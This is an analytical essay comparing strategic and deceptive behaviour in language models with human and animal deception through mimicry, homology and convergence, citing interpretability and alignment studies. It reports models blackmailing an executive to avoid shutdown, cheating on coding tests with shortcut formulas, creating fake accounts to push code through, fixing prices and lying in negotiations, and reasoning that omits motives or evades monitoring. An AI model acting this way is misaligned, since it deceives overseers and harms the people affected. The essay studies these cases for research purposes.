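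Convergence also requires the two lineages to reach the trait independently. Dolphins and sharks became streamlined separately, whereas language models learned to write from human writing. English usually puts the verb before its object, and Japanese puts it after. Both orders work, so the need to communicate can't explain why a model trained on English uses the English one. Convergence is a better explanation for the mechanisms that produce the sentences, which the network has to develop for itself.

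Human text is also full of strategy, including poker manuals, histories of espionage and analyses of Kuhn's game. If a language model bluffs with the jack one time in three, it may have worked out the rate from the payoffs or remembered it. Changing the stakes would reveal a model that had only memorized that rate. But a model that correctly switched to one time in five might still have learned the general formula from a textbook.

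A developer could get better evidence by removing every discussion of bluffing from a model's training text and then rewarding the model for winning at cards. If it began to bluff, as DeepNash did, that would be much closer to a case of convergence. Ordinary language models learn from text that includes those discussions, so although self-taught programs prove that a system can become strategic without human examples, they can't show that a language model's strategies arose that way.

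## Mimicry, borrowing and parallel evolution

Many hoverflies have the yellow and black bands of a wasp but no sting. This is mimicry, in which the fly's bands depend on the wasp's. If wasps were blue, birds would learn to avoid blue insects, and selection would favor blue hoverflies. That dependence distinguishes mimicry from independent convergence. Mimicry also differs from homology, because flies and wasps did not inherit the bands from a common ancestor. A language model's writing also depends on human writing, since the model would write differently if people did.

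### Stripes, borrowed genes and repeated mutations

Biologists call the hoverfly's resemblance to a wasp mimicry. A third party causes it, here the birds that take the fly's bands as a sign of a sting. The fly only has to look like a wasp to birds, so it doesn't need the machinery for stinging. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, mention gopher snakes, which look and sound like rattlesnakes when they shake their tails in dry brush. A gopher snake has no rattle and relies on the brush for the sound, so it would make little noise on bare rock.

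Species can also come to resemble each other when a gene passes from one to another. Walter Fitch (2000), a molecular biologist, uses the term xenology for genes that share an ancestor but reached at least one of their present species by such a transfer. He counts it as a type of homology, the only one in which descent includes a step that is not from parent to offspring. In *Classifying Convergences in the Light of Horizontal Gene Transfer*, McInerney (2025) describes several groups of plant-eating insects, not one another's closest relatives, that acquired from microbes a similar gene for an enzyme that breaks down plant cell walls. The insects and the microbes share a mechanism because the gene for it was transferred, but they share only the part that this gene encodes.

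An observer can't always tell from a trait whether an organism borrowed the mechanism behind it. In two species of marine bacteria, every strain examined makes compounds that capture iron. According to McInerney, some strains use inherited genes to do this. Others use a different set of genes from another lineage, and in some cases these replaced the inherited ones.

In parallelism, separate lineages change the same inherited parts in the same way. Colobine monkeys and the ancestors of cattle both adapted lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks open bacteria, for use in a stomach where food ferments. Fitch reports that the monkeys' enzyme changed in nine places, and that five of those changes also occurred in the cattle lineage. Similar pressures caused the resemblance, but they acted on a gene that both lineages already had. The two enzymes therefore share much of their mechanism, partly through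 inheritance and partly because the same changes occurred independently in each lineage.

### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober analyze mimicry in terms of an original, a mimic and a receiver. The original has a visible feature, S1, that normally indicates another feature, F. The mimic has a similar visible feature, S2, because of how receivers react to the resemblance. For example, a toy might play the word "hello" when a child switches it on. When a person says "hello" (S1), it usually indicates an intention to greet (F). The toy makes the same sound (S2) because its designers knew how children would take it, but it has no intention to greet anyone.

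From this they argue against inferring consciousness in many AI systems:

1. In cases of mimicry, S2 is not normally enough to infer F.
2. An important range of AI systems are mimics of features that indicate consciousness in people.
3. In those systems, therefore, such features are not enough to infer consciousness.

The first premise depends on what explains the visible feature. A monarch butterfly's coloring accompanies its poison. The viceroy butterfly has similar coloring because predators avoid monarchs, and this explanation holds whether or not the viceroy is toxic.

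For the second premise, Schwitzgebel and Pober point to pretraining, which rewards only resemblance to human text. If everyone wrote that the capital of California was Fresno, a network trained on their text would write it too, although the capital would still be Sacramento. Copying alone would not make the network a mimic. Someone who crosses a stream on the same stones as the person ahead, to keep his feet dry, is imitating but not mimicking, because his copying isn't explained by its effect on a receiver. Language models count as mimics because developers build them to produce text that readers will find meaningful. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that post-training can also reward correct answers and successful actions, which makes models less purely mimics, but they think the humanlike surface still comes mainly from pretraining.

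Their conclusion leaves open whether a mimic has F. For example, the viceroy would be poisonous if producing a poison were the easiest way to grow a monarch's wing pattern. Someone who thinks a mimic has F can look for direct evidence of it or argue that S2 requires F. The second approach works better when receivers are hard to fool. They observe, for example, that the obvious way to act for years as if one had a long-term memory is to have one.

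On this view, if aliens cooperated, communicated and pursued goals as well as we do, we should assume by default that they were conscious because, unlike systems trained to imitate humans, they were not shaped to resemble us. How a system came to exist is therefore evidence about what it has inside, even when two systems behave equally well.

### The gaming problem

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, two philosophers who study animal minds, reached a similar conclusion in an essay on York University's news site, YFile (2023). They start from a conversation in which LaMDA, a Google language model, told an engineer that it was deeply afraid of being turned off. Their reasoning runs as follows:

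1. In people, reports of feelings are good evidence of feelings.
2. A language model's training data contain a wealth of information about which reports people find believable.
3. A model that feels nothing can draw on those data to produce the same reports.
4. The model's reports are therefore not evidence that it feels anything.

Andrews and Birch use the term "gaming" for when an AI system reproduces behavior that people take as evidence of feeling, whether or not it feels anything. Gaming requires no intention to deceive. Imitation alone could produce it, and so could a reward for satisfying users, if people enjoy talking to a system that seems to have feelings. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that interrupts its advertising copy for soldering irons to insist that it is miserable. Even that would prove little, because their essay contains the same outburst and would soon enter the training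 data. Nonverbal behavior has the same weakness as evidence. Engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard, but it only converts pressure into a facial expression.

Animals don't raise this problem, because they can't have learned from human writing how an animal in pain ought to behave. For example, Scientific American recounts an experiment in which researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks and recorded how strong a shock made them abandon their shells.

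The fourth step is a little too strong under the law of likelihood. Suppose frightened people say they are afraid half the time and calm people say so one time in a hundred. Saying so then favors fear by 50 to 1. If a model would make the same report 50 percent of the time if it had feelings and 45 percent of the time if it didn't, the report favors feelings by only 1.1 to 1. That is still evidence, but almost any other consideration would outweigh it.

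### From feelings to schemes

Both arguments concern consciousness, but much of their reasoning also applies if F is a mechanism, such as a representation of the victim's beliefs that guides the lie. If training selected a system for its resemblance to human schemers, that resemblance is not enough to show that the system has the mechanism. The first premise of the mimicry argument therefore applies unchanged, as does the contrast with animals, since a chimpanzee that hides its reach from a rival was not trained on descriptions of hiding.

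The second premise carries over only in part. Pretraining does reward resemblance to human text, including text about fraud. But the fake accounts Mythos 5 created in the July 2026 test served its task, which may explain them better than any reader's reaction to humanlike text. The accounts themselves were mimics in the full sense. They resembled independent users because a maintainer would take several such users as a sign of real support. Mythos 5 could create these mimics without being one itself, as a human swindler does when running fake accounts.

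Success at strategy can require some of F, whereas a convincing description of pain may not. A system that keeps deceiving an alert investigator needs some information about what the investigator has found out, because it has to respond to those findings. But this establishes F only at a coarse level. DeepNash and Ataraxos, for example, exploited hidden information in Stratego by different means. Unlike a hoverfly, a mimic of a schemer can also be harmful. A fake account can get malicious code accepted whatever mechanism produced it.

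Gaming is a stronger reason to doubt a model's apparent honesty than its apparent deceit. A model may get better ratings by seeming to have feelings, but it rarely gets them by seeming to scheme, unless someone has asked it to play a villain. Developers train against visible scheming, which rewards looking honest. Models also learn from human text that describes at length how honest people talk and how investigators catch liars.

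### A verdict that no evidence could overturn

The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, warns that calling behavior mimicry can protect a conclusion from all evidence. In his account, someone starts out convinced that a certain kind of entity can't have some capacity, sees behavior that would count as evidence of that capacity in anyone else, and reclassifies it as imitation. Any of these steps can be reasonable, but they become a trap when no possible behavior could change the conclusion.

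Gilestro's historical case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in eighteenth-century Boston. Printers refused her poems because they did not believe an African woman could have written them, and eighteen prominent men attested that she had only after examining her. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He identified no technical fault in the poems, and Gilestro asks what poem could have changed Jefferson's mind.

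Gilestro proposes that skeptics state, before the results are in, what measurable evidence would change their minds, and that they accept the same evidence in people and animals. He also argues from probability. Suppose a skeptic claims that a system lacks a hidden essence, E, which has no effect on its behavior or internal workings. Every possible observation is then as probable with E as without it, so no observation can be evidence about whether the system has E.

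Gilestro argues that calling something a mimic implies that it lacks a property, since otherwise it would be doing the same thing as the original. This is a fair objection to some uses of the word "mimicry", but it does not defeat Schwitzgebel and Pober, whose definition concerns only why the resemblance exists. Under that definition, a viceroy that proved toxic to some predators could still be a mimic. They come closer to assuming that mimics lack the property when they call all current arguments for consciousness in mimicking systems dubious, because they do not say what would persuade them today.

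A skeptic about strategy can meet Gilestro's demand more easily. For instance, the skeptic could agree to concede if researchers find a representation of the victim's beliefs and can change the lie by changing that representation. Gilestro is also suspicious of critics who routinely object to how a system does something and ignore what it does. That warning sign suits his topic, intelligence, but it does not apply here, because a claim that two systems share a mechanism is about how they work.

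Gilestro also argues that since we judge crows and bees intelligent by their behavior, behavior should count as evidence for silicon too. It should, but it should count for less, because bees did not learn from a record of what impresses people. Gilestro treats a system's history as evidence as well. He imagines people finding a language model aboard an alien probe, with the same behavior and internal representations as one of ours, and expects many to think it more likely to be intelligent than ours. The mimicry argument would give them a good reason to think so if nobody had trained the alien model on human text.

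### How well each category fits

Mimicry describes pretraining best, and is a less accurate description once reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks. In workshop slides, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) call mimics that begin to evolve independently of the original an intermediate case. A model that learned from human text and then practiced on real software seems to be an example.

Borrowing resembles imitation learning in that information passes from people to models. But a borrowed gene can work in its new host because almost all organisms use the same genetic code. The fungus *Podospora anserina*, for example, acquired a cluster of 23 genes from *Aspergillus*, a distant relative, and uses it to make the same toxin. A network has no comparable way to turn a paragraph about fraud into the mental processes behind it, so the analogy fits the transfer of wording and explicit methods, but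 not of those processes.

Even a piece transferred intact may do something new. McInerney notes that a transferred promoter, a stretch of DNA that helps switch genes on, can produce a trait unrelated to anything in the donor. Similarly, a persuasion technique from a sales manual could become part of an attack on a software project.

For parallelism, people and models would have to start with the same resources for producing the trait, as the monkeys and cattle started with the same gene. An infant's brain and an untrained network have little in common. The best case for parallelism is mind-reading, if Heyes is right about it, because a child and a network would then learn it partly from the same material. Two copies of one base language model that separately learned the same trick would be a much clearer example.

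### Recognizing homology in behavior

Biologists have long used three criteria that the zoologist Adolf Remane set out in 1952. Ereshefsky explains how ethologists adapted them from body parts to behavior:

- **Position.** The behavior occupies the same place in a larger pattern, such as a courtship ritual.
- **Special quality.** The behavior is so complex and distinctive that it is unlikely to have evolved twice. Web weaving in spiders, with its many different steps, is an example.
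- **Intermediate forms.** A graded series connects a simple version of the behavior to a more complex one.

A model's fake accounts could easily meet the first criterion. In a human fraud, invented supporters might appear after a refusal and before a renewed request, and a model can learn that order from text. The accounts could also meet the second criterion if they followed an elaborate human scheme in detail. Such a match would make coincidence unlikely, but it would be as good evidence of copying as of homology.

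The third criterion is harder to satisfy. Developers can save a network at many stages of training and watch a behavior become more complex, but those stages connect the finished model to its own random starting weights, not to a person. A historian might instead find a graded series of texts, from simple swindles to elaborate ones, ending with the model's own messages. That series would be good evidence of the scheme's ancestry as text.

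Even meeting all three criteria would not be enough for the continuity argument, because the criteria can identify a shared behavior without identifying its mechanism, as with the singing grasshoppers.

### Why useless similarities are good evidence, except in imitators

Darwin proposed another test, based on whether a trait is useful. He thought adaptive traits were "almost valueless" for working out ancestry, because unrelated animals can adapt to similar conditions. Sober's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (2010) contrasts the torpedo shape of sharks and dolphins, which is useful to both, with the tailbones of humans and monkeys. A tailbone is useless to a human, so common ancestry is by far the best explanation for why humans share it with monkeys. Darwin wrote that such organs bear "the stamp of inutility" (quoted in NCSE's *Vestiges as Evidence for Evolution*).

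Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, examined this principle mathematically. Let p be the probability that a species has the trait, t the time since the supposed common ancestor, and r the rate at which the trait changes. If p stays constant over time, two species are more likely to share the trait with a common ancestor than without one by a factor of

1 + [(1 − p) / p] × e^(−2rt)

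When the split is very recent, this factor is close to 1/p. A shared trait that 90 percent of species have favors common ancestry by only 1.1 to 1, while one that 1 percent have favors it by 100 to 1. The factor falls toward 1 as t grows.

Their model of selection largely supports Darwin. A shared trait is weaker evidence of common ancestry than a neutral one if selection pushes lineages toward it, and stronger evidence if it is harmful. But they found an exception when selection holds a trait in place and slows its change, as it may have done for the genetic code and the bones of the forelimb. Such traits are excellent evidence of ancestry even though they are useful.

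The principle holds only if nothing in the second lineage favors the useless trait. In an imitator, training does favor it. For example, people who invent expense claims might use the digit 7 too often. If only one unrelated forger in a hundred had this habit, the shared habit would favor a common origin by up to 100 to 1. But pretraining rewards a network for predicting those 7s, so the habit is useful to the network even though it is useless to the forger. A network with the human mechanism might show the habit 97 percent of the time, and a network with a different mechanism 95 percent of the time. The habit would then favor the human mechanism by only 1.02 to 1.

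The 7s would still be strong evidence that the network had learned from human claims, just as copied mistakes reveal a manuscript's source. Darwin's principle can therefore still trace the ancestry of the text, but not of the mechanism that produces it. A human error that training had punished from the beginning would help, since harmful traits are better evidence of common ancestry than neutral ones in Sober and Steel's analysis. But developers usually punish human errors only after pretraining has rewarded them, so an error that persists may be left over from the text.

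### Looking where imitation earns nothing

Better evidence has to come from features that training did not reward for being humanlike, such as behavior in situations far from the training text. Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead, so they were not merely repeating what they had seen. Researchers could give a model a deception task that no text describes and that strains human abilities, such as keeping 300 invented people consistent for a year. A person would mix them up in characteristic ways. If a model made the same mistakes without examples to copy, a shared limitation would become more plausible.

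Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal activity. Gilestro cites work by Arditi and colleagues, who found one direction in each of 13 models that controls whether the model refuses a request, and could use it to turn refusal up or down. A similar experiment could change a model's representation of a maintainer's suspicions and check whether its messages become more cautious. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) used classifiers trained on internal activity to check several models' statements about their own consciousness. The same approach could help determine whether a model that outputs a false statement represents it as false.

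Darwin's principle that useless traits are better evidence of common descent than useful ones applies more strongly to a network's internals than to its output, because pretraining rewards only the output for being humanlike. If a model and a brain both represented beliefs in the same roundabout way, and it served no purpose in either, neither imitation of the output nor the demands of the task would easily explain the match. An efficient representation would be weaker evidence, because the two systems might arrive at it separately.

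Researchers could also compare how abilities break down in networks and in people. Ereshefsky describes experiments that damaged small areas of chicks' brains. Chicks with damage to an area involved in imprinting, by which a chick learns to recognize its mother, could still learn visual distinctions, while damage to an area involved in learning those distinctions did not impair imprinting. Researchers could similarly disable the part of a network that tracks a victim's beliefs and see which other abilities fail. The network might lose the ability to invent new lies but still recite familiar ones, or it might lose both. If brain injuries in people separated the same abilities, it would be more likely that the network and the human brain share an organization, at least at a coarse level. Researchers would have to disable part of the network rather than ask it to write like a confused or drunken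 liar, because it could draw on many descriptions of such a liar.

### What each category would predict

An observer who has seen a model invent supporters once may want to predict what it will do next. If the model's resemblance to a human swindler is mimicry, it should hold where human text or human raters shaped it and become unreliable elsewhere, like the gopher snake's rattle on bare rock. The observer should not assume that the model has the rest of a swindler's psychology, such as a fear of exposure or a plan for the money. The resemblance should also change if developers change which outputs they reward.

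If the model borrowed the scheme, the scheme should appear in situations like those in the source text, perhaps with details that make no sense in the new setting. Genes that have moved between species can also look out of place. Fitch says they produce bizarre family trees, which alert biologists to recent transfers. An observer who knows the scheme was borrowed has reason to predict the steps the text describes, but little basis for predicting how the model will improvise when one of them fails.

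Parallelism would support more detailed predictions than independent convergence, which would support predictions only about performance, such as how often a capable player bluffs at given stakes. Someone who had studied the monkeys' lysozyme would know which gene to examine in cattle and could guess which parts of it had changed. Similarly, someone who had seen training alter a deceptive mechanism in one language model could expect similar training to have a similar effect on that mechanism in another model copied from the same base. A psychologist's knowledge of human liars would help make such predictions about models only if people and models built their deception from some of the same parts.

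## Where strategic behavior in language models comes from

Researchers can trace the source of a language model's behavior by changing either its pretraining text or its later training, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the behavior changes. They can also look inside a finished model for parts that influence the behavior and check whether those parts had already formed during pretraining.

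### Changing what the text says about AI

Human text contains many descriptions of AI systems, including stories about AIs such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A model that has learned to answer as an AI might then act like the AIs in those descriptions. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is behavior that conflicts with what the developers intended.

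*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the idea by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced most documents that discussed AI, about 9 percent of the total, with repeats of other documents. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The invented documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

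The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. One action was always tempting for an AI with aims of its own, because it would bring more resources, for example, or prevent a shutdown. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

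| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose misconduct 50 percent of the time, so the 51 percent rate does not show that stories about bad AIs made the model favor misconduct. The reductions are better evidence. Removing text about AI lowered the rate considerably, which suggests that ordinary text about AI makes models less well behaved. Adding examples of good behavior lowered it much further, even on questions that no document had covered, so the model had learned something more general than answers to particular questions.

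Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, using examples of good replies and pairs of better and worse ones. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one that had seen good examples. Oddly, the model that had seen extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to misconduct may make it easier for later training to target, which would mean that models don't simply adopt the behavior they read about.

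The good examples also worked when introduced late in training. One model received them only in the last 1 percent of its base training, and after post-training it chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that received them throughout. This is easier to explain if the documents mostly changed what the network predicts an AI will do than if they built new abilities.

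The experiment used only questions that took one step to answer, and choosing a deceptive action from a list is much easier than carrying it out. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting weights, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning.

Still, the design resembles a breeding experiment. If a breeder raises two lines of foxes in the same conditions and one line is tamer, the breeder has good evidence that the difference is inherited. Here the researchers kept the network's design the same and varied a small part of the text, so the difference in conduct very probably came from the text. But the breeder still doesn't know whether the tame foxes feel less fear or are merely slower to react to it, and the researchers' result likewise doesn't establish what mechanism the text produced in the network.

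The source of the training documents is a further reason not to infer a human mechanism from this result. Language models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents, and the AIs in them never existed. The documents changed the trained models' behavior only by describing behavior, since they did not come from the thinking of any human who was scheming or resisting the temptation to scheme.

Marks and colleagues give an even simpler example, a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's responses in German. The statement determined which language the model used, but it could not have taught the model German.

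### What rewards can create

A model may learn a strategy during reinforcement learning, or it may already have the strategy and learn to use it more often. Reinforcement learning can only reward strategies the model tries. If a model tries a strategy once in a thousand attempts, it will try it about 100 times in 100,000 attempts, and each of those can be rewarded. If it would try the strategy once in a trillion attempts, training will almost certainly never reward it. Learning from human text makes a model fairly likely to try many human strategies from the start, so reinforcement learning is more likely to reinforce those than strategies nobody has written about.

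Rewards can also build a strategy from pieces. If a plan has four independent steps and the model takes each one time in a hundred, it will complete the whole plan about once in 100 million attempts. But if each step earns some reward, training can make the first step common, then the second, until the model regularly carries out a plan that the base model would almost never have produced. Whether rewards select existing strategies or create new ones therefore depends partly on which intermediate steps developers reward. The self-taught Go programs are an extreme case, because they began with random moves and had no human strategies to select from.

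The evidence is mixed on whether post-training gives language models new abilities or mostly draws out existing ones. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data, which supports the second view. But Donoway and colleagues, also in 2025, trained small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to gain new abilities. Both tasks are very different from deceiving people. Marks and colleagues consider the general question very poorly understood, and expect that much longer post-training would leave more room for new behavior.

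Selection can nevertheless have surprisingly wide effects, as when training on insecure code led a model to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by treating each training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. On this view, the change follows Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(code | malicious) / P(code | careful)

Suppose the network starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the assistant is a malicious programmer rather than a careful one. If a malicious programmer writes insecure code half the time and a careful one does so one time in 200, each example of insecure code multiplies those odds by 100. The probability of malice rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent after one example and about 99 percent after two. Malicious people also do other harmful things, so the network then predicts that the assistant will do them too.

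This account explains why the trained model did not become broadly misaligned when researchers left the insecure code unchanged but had the user ask for it explicitly. Given such a request, a careful programmer may write insecure code as readily as a malicious one, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praising the performance teaches the child to act, but does not teach bullying the way praising real bullying would.

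In these experiments, researchers trained models on examples of misconduct they had prepared. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as showing that the same spread can occur in realistic post-training. They also report that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent the spread. Good tendencies that a model learns from text may therefore give little protection if later training provides evidence of a bad character.

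### A character that the network already knew

If post-training selects a character, the network must already have had a representation of something like that character. Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of such representations to the way evolution turned one ancestral forelimb into arms, flippers and wings. But this comparison is about descent from base model to assistant, and doesn't explain how the base model's characters are related to people.

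There is good evidence that post-training reuses what a model learned in pretraining. Researchers can break a network's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one kind of thing, and features found in a base model usually still work after post-training. In 2025, Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, and found a feature they could adjust to increase or reduce the misconduct. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activity that corresponds to how closely a character resembles the assistant. Helpful human professionals are near the assistant on this scale, which already exists in the base models.

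Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased. Features that post-training creates from scratch could be harder to interpret than inherited ones, and researchers would then mostly find the inherited ones.

The most humanlike interpretation of an assistant's deception is that it draws on what the network learned from predicting real deceivers. On this view, the network had to learn much of what drives deceivers, such as ambition or resentment, to predict them well, and those drives now shape what the assistant does. Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous behavior in AI systems to have causes that people recognize. If so, a psychologist's knowledge of human liars would be a useful starting point for understanding a lying assistant.

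On the rival reading, the network models characters as a novelist does. A novelist can say what a poisoner would do next without feeling the poisoner's hatred, and may make mistakes no poisoner would. The insecure-code result fits this reading at least as well as the humanlike one, because inferring malice from sabotaged code is something a reader needs to do and the saboteur doesn't. Some of the characters available to the network also aren't human. Features for chatbots and video game characters are often active while the model generates the assistant's replies.

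On a third view, the network matters more than the character. Its supporters picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, with alien aims of its own and the assistant as its mask. Marks and colleagues argue against the strong form of this view on the grounds that post-trained models seldom show coherent goals outside a conversation. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the words as part of a data file and completed the file. An actor still has desires offstage, but the model showed little sign of any here. This is a difficulty for the shoggoth view, and equally for the idea that there is a humanlike agent behind the role.

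### Pushing a model toward desperation

Emotions affect human strategy. Someone facing ruin may blackmail a person he would otherwise have left alone. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something comparable in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. After some cleaning, this gave a direction in that activity for each emotion, much like the direction for cats in the subliminal learning experiments.

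The emotion directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For instance, the researchers wrote a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. Activity along the directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case study in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar scenario to test what the directions do. In it, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive named Kyle may be about to wipe it and is having an affair. When they pushed the network's activity toward desperation by 5 percent of its typical size, the model blackmailed Kyle in 72 percent of trials. Equal pushes away from desperation and toward calm each reduced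 the rate to zero, and a push away from calm produced blackmail in 66 percent of trials.

Other emotions had less obvious effects. A mild push toward anger increased blackmail, but a stronger one reduced it, apparently because it disrupted planning. In one such trial, the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Reducing nervousness increased blackmail and led the model to express fewer moral reservations. Pushes toward happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is pleasant can't alone explain the results.

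The same direction also affected very different misconduct. In seven programming tasks, no legitimate solution could pass all the tests, so the model could either admit this or cheat. It cheated in about 5 percent of trials when strongly pushed away from desperation and about 70 percent when strongly pushed toward it. In one task, the model had to write a program that added up lists of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in every test list rose in equal steps, so a shortcut formula passed the tests, although it could give wrong totals for other lists. In a transcript of this task, activity along the desperate direction rose as the model's attempts failed and fell once the shortcut worked.

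The case for a humanlike mechanism is fairly strong. One internal variable responds to failure and threat, and raising it makes both blackmail and cheating more likely. Nervousness seems to restrain such behavior, and too much anger spoils a plan. Human emotions are organized in roughly the same way, and nobody designed the network to be like this.

But the researchers found the directions by using stories, which often show desperate characters taking drastic action. The network may use the direction to predict what such a character does next, without being in any state that resembles desperation. The anger result also fits this explanation, because enraged characters in fiction often ruin their own plans. Researchers could test the two explanations by finding situations in which desperate people act differently from desperate characters in fiction. In those situations, a network that had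 learned from the characters would act like them.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and stress that the mechanism may be quite different from the brain's. A desperate person usually stays desperate for a while, but the researchers found no lasting activity in the network that carries the assistant's emotion from word to word. The directions track whichever emotion matters for the current passage, and the network can recover the assistant's earlier emotion from previous words when needed. In *how emotions affect llms*, the Luo Lab at Stanford University calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

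This difference may matter less than it seems for predicting behavior. On either reading, monitoring the desperate direction could help predict whether a model is about to cheat. The difference would matter for predictions that depend on how human emotions last and fade, such as whether a model that has just been threatened will be more reckless in its next, unrelated task.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the act

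Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can affect what follows because the network takes it as input, and in some cases it appears to explain the act well. In the blackmail trials that pushed the model toward desperation, the model listed its options with growing urgency, concluded that it had to threaten Kyle, and did so. In a trial without blackmail, it wrote that it should not jump to conclusions without enough evidence.

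The programming trials show that a model's written reasoning can describe its method accurately but omit its motive. On the task of adding up lists, the model cheated in 30 percent of trials without any push and in every trial with a push toward desperation. Yet the reasoning in the example that Sofroniew and colleagues give contains no clear sign of desperation. It describes how the model noticed the pattern in the test lists and chose the formula, and there is no reason to doubt that those steps occurred, but it leaves out the influence that made the model willing to take them.

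Sometimes a model's reasoning and its answer conflict. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. The reasoning did not produce the "No", which Marks and colleagues attribute to a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple questions of this type. A more serious example occurred in the simulated versions of the July 2026 test, where added evidence changed what Mythos 5 said about the harm of an attack but did not stop it from attacking.

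People's stated reasons have gaps similar to those in models' explanations, so an incomplete explanation doesn't show that a model works differently from a person. But these gaps do make a model's humanlike written reasoning weak evidence that its internal processing resembles human deliberation.

Models' written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The more a model can work out without writing, the less an observer can assume that its written steps led to its answer.

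### How much of the mechanism researchers can trace

Someone who distrusts what a model writes can examine its internal activity. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In the update of December 3, 2026, Lindsey explains that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because AI systems have attacked real people and systems and developers need to know why. The new work includes watching for misconduct that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

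In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design of an early image model, with the same size and training data, made at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. That layer had originally made almost no sense, which was partly why many people concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If the same is true of language models, comparing their mechanisms with human ones will become much easier. But knowing what each neuron responds to is only a start, because it does not explain why a model as a whole behaves strategically, such as by deceiving someone.

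Researchers can also find mechanisms that aren't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used standard methods to find activity related to the people's emotions. The false result came from running many statistical tests without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives.

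The emotion experiments are less vulnerable to this criticism than a probe alone would be, because the researchers changed the network's activity and different emotions changed its behavior in different ways. Random interference would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But the experiments identified a few variables and their effects, and revealed much less about the steps between them. Otsuka's test for homology compares two causal diagrams arrow by arrow. Researchers have so far drawn only a few of the arrows for deception in a model, and psychologists have no complete diagram of human deception to compare them with.

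### The parts of a strategic act

The parts of a strategic act may have different origins. According to Marks and colleagues, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a simulated business and maximize its profits, it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. Such an act follows a familiar story, uses concepts such as trust and rivalry, requires some planning, and serves a motive.

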